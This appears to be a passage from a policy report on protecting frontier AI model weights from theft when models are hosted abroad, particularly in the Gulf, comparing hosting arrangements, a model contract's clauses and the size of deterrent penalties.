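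If Anthropic is right about the competition, somebody else has to make all the companies pay for security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Voluntary policies are already common, but they only describe what companies intend to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Microsoft and G42, and lists the security of weights among their shared elements.

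### Keep the weights at home and sell access

The simplest way to avoid the dangers of foreign hosting is to keep the weights in the United States and let foreign customers use the models over the internet. In late 2024 Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, an AI news site, that weights would be significantly harder to secure if developers built abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, added that the United States has less ability to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. These are opinions, but keeping the weights at home has a clear legal advantage, because a foreign court can't send police into an American data center.

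Some of a model's abilities can be copied abroad even when its weights stay at home. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation needs only the model's answers, so it works wherever the servers are. It is therefore a reason to watch customers more closely, but not to send the weights abroad.

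A better objection is that foreign customers can't rely on the service. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite the American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. A country that uses AI to defend its power grid would understandably want more control over its access.

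However, moving the weights gives the customer this control only if the developer gives up its power to withdraw the key. The host state would then have much of what a thief would want. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, with open-weight models as a backup. That would give customers some of the reliability they want at much less risk to the weights, although a guarantee from Washington is less credible after what happened in June.

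### Run models abroad, but train and research at home

Brookings argues that governments should decide which work can go to which country, and under what conditions, instead of allowing or forbidding all foreign data centers. It is most concerned about sites that develop new models, including those that run existing models for research. Its project started publishing in August 2026 and has so far mostly set out the questions. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in the answers because it builds data centers abroad.

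Security is a good reason to keep research at home. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to obtain the techniques behind AI progress and proposes five levels of protection for them. The techniques are in code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and some could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND concludes that they are far harder to contain than weights. A limit on outbound data that delays the theft of a terabyte by three years would not noticeably delay the theft of a few lines of code.

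The commercial cost also looks modest. Training does not need to be near customers. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, reports that American developers have already committed most of their training to long-term deals through 2027. Running models for businesses is the larger market still open to Gulf data centers.

Keeping research at home protects the developer's methods and its next model, but not the model already in Abu Dhabi, because serving customers requires a complete copy there. The boundary between research and serving customers is also hard to police, because developers now train models partly by running them on large numbers of problems and scoring the answers. A data center built for customers could do some of this work at night, and a developer short of computing power would be tempted to use it.

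### Host under strict terms between governments

In *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Kody McKinley, an Army veteran who worked on military cyber operations, proposes a standard deal for the Gulf. Developers would keep the weights in protected hardware and log every access for American auditors. If banned suppliers or staff touched the system, the contract would automatically reduce the available computing power until someone verified a fix. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) proposes putting location trackers in chips and making each year's imports depend on compliance. The trackers would help catch smuggled chips but would not detect copied weights.

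A government agreement is attractive mainly because it deals directly with the host state, which a contract with the operator can't bind. It can also draw on what each side wants from the other, including chips, investment and military protection.

Strict terms only help if someone enforces them for years. The War on the Rocks article acknowledges that compliance can look strict on paper and fail in practice. The home state can also lose interest, as the United States did in July 2026 when it dropped the license conditions on G42's new chips. An automatic penalty can cut off a host's computing power, but it cannot retrieve a model the host has already copied.

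### Host freely with trusted partners

Others worry more about losing the Gulf to China. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, favors faster export approvals for "AI allies," and Hussain wants fewer limits on chips for the Emirates. On this view, if the United States refused, customers would turn to Huawei, and the United States would lose the business and its influence over how the region uses AI.

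The evidence for this is mixed. The War on the Rocks article says that American reporting rules made Huawei's data centers in Riyadh more attractive to some buyers, but it found no documented wave of customers moving to them. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes how the Emirates kept its options open even after getting American technology, with the state-backed fund MGX investing in both Stargate UAE and France's Mistral, and an Abu Dhabi university building a reasoning model on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. A sensible buyer would want a second supplier no matter how generous the first one was.

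The relationship with a trusted host can also change, and the host would permanently keep any copy of the weights it had stolen. This matters less for an ordinary commercial model, because the copy will probably be outdated in a year or two. It matters much more for a model that could help its owner build a better one.

### What a theft costs when open models are close behind

The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by some months, so what a thief gains from stealing a closed model is mostly earlier access to its capabilities. Suppose the gap is eight months, and a thief starts leaking a compressed copy through the model's answers on the day the model is released. At the rate in the earlier example, this takes 223 days, so the thief gets less than a month's advantage over someone who waits for an open model. A thief who copies the weights in 13 minutes gets the full eight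 months.

The gap is wider on some dangerous tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result. The best closed models did so on about 20. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

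The testers had turned off system-level safeguards on the closed models. The comparison therefore doesn't reflect ordinary use, but it is very relevant to theft, since a thief would remove the safeguards too. The tests were few and covered only one type of task, so the gap may be narrower on others.

Theft can harm the developer too, even when its lead is short. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A new model therefore has more value to lose, though it may lose it faster than its predecessor did. If the model can do AI research by itself, the thief could also use it to build a successor before the lead runs out, and the advantage might not fade at all. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard with this kind of model in mind.

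A developer could wait to send a model abroad until open-weight models have caught up with it, including on the most dangerous tasks. Customers in the Gulf would run that older model locally and use the newest one over the internet. The table sorts AI work this way, ordered by what a thief would gain, but where to draw the lines is a matter of judgment.

| What runs abroad | What a thief would gain | Where it could go |
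|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Customers' data, but no secret weights | Anywhere the customers accept |
| An older closed model that open ones match | Very little | A friendly country, on commercial terms |
| A current commercial model | Some months' lead, and a copy without safeguards | Home for now, or abroad on the strict terms below |
| Training, research and unreleased models | The next model and the methods behind it | Home |

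OpenAI's local service in the Emirates uses GPT-5.2, which probably belongs in the second row or close to it. The third row is the difficult one, because customers will press for the newest model and a developer with expensive servers in the Gulf will want to keep them in use.

### A model contract

For a developer that decides to put a current model in Abu Dhabi anyway, the table compares a looser and a stricter version of each of six clauses and gives the evidence for the stricter one.

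| Clause | Looser version | Stricter version | Evidence for the stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The operator, with American escorts | The developer employs everyone who can reach the servers | Case histories and audits; judgment alone on whether private vetting is enough |
| Where the keys are held | In the data center | In the United States, with permission renewed every 30 minutes | Case histories and laboratory attacks; judgment alone on the 30 minutes |
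| Who may inspect without notice | Nobody, since visits are by appointment | American inspectors who already have visas | Audits and calculations support frequent visits; judgment alone on surprise |
| What the host state waives | Nothing | The power to demand the weights or to punish staff for refusing | Legal texts offer partial precedents; judgment alone that a host would keep its word |
| What ends the arrangement | A finding of breach after an investigation | Lost contact, refused entry or a sale of the operator | Enforcement records and case histories; judgment alone on the exact triggers |
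| What the penalty is | A fine for the operator | Loss of future chips and models, plus a large deposit | Calculation; judgment alone on the amounts |

Keeping two custodians present at all times is affordable, since it takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Finding cleared employees may be harder, as Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the AI industry and notes that many of the industry's engineers are not citizens. The second custodian protects against a corrupt colleague but not against a government that arrests them both. The developer should therefore also require approval from someone in the United States before anyone copies or moves the weights.

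The clause on encryption keys has the best evidence of any clause, from the contrast between Apple and Microsoft. But that evidence concerns stored data, and the security of a running model also depends on the hardware, so the permission should expire quickly.

Surprise inspections are probably better than announced ones, but neither the CFIUS records nor GAO's audits compare the two, so nobody knows how much they would add. If inspectors had to apply for a visa before each visit, the application would alert the host state. To avoid this, the host state could issue visas a year in advance. The contract should treat any refusal to admit an inspector as a serious breach, whatever the excuse.

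The host's waiver, its promise not to demand the weights, is the clause with the least evidence that it would hold under pressure. Countries that launch American satellites have agreed to restricted areas and to the return of debris, so the request is not unreasonable. But the Soviets bugged an embassy that was protected by international law. The promise would still be useful because the demand itself would be a breach. If the host ordered an engineer to hand over the weights, the United States could respond without proving that anyone had copied them.

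Automatic triggers avoid delays like those in CFIUS's case against T-Mobile, which took three years. They should switch the model off only for serious events and impose smaller penalties for smaller breaches. The monitors at Chinese launch sites had no such middle option and could only complain or cancel the launch. The War on the Rocks article also suggests moving the service automatically to a data center in an allied country. This would make the developer less reluctant to shut down a suspicious site, but it wouldn't help customers whose data must stay in the Emirates.

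To deter a host state from cheating, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If the state would gain $1 billion from the weights and had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. The $1 billion figure is the most that the draft standard expects an attacker to spend. The largest CFIUS fine was $60 million. Canceling an order for 35,000 chips at $40,000 each would block a $1.4 billion purchase, but the host would keep its money, so it might lose much less than that.

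It is easier to raise the chance of catching a cheater than to raise the penalty. Proving that someone copied a file is hard, but an inspector can easily prove that guards turned her away, and the developer can prove that a log stopped. If penalties for such visible breaches raised the chance of punishing a cheater to 50%, a loss of just over $2 billion would be enough to deter cheating. The developer could ask for part of this sum as an advance deposit in an American bank, so that it wouldn't have to collect that part after a breach.

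Specialists seem to agree that deterrence matters. In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ahead of every technical measure. Confidential computing came fourth. Staff of Irregular, a company that sells security testing, helped design the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the survey's recommendations on testing and audits. Irregular has less to gain from a deterrence strategy. The ranking doesn't establish how large a penalty should be, or whether a president would impose it on an ally that hosts American troops and has invested heavily in the United States.
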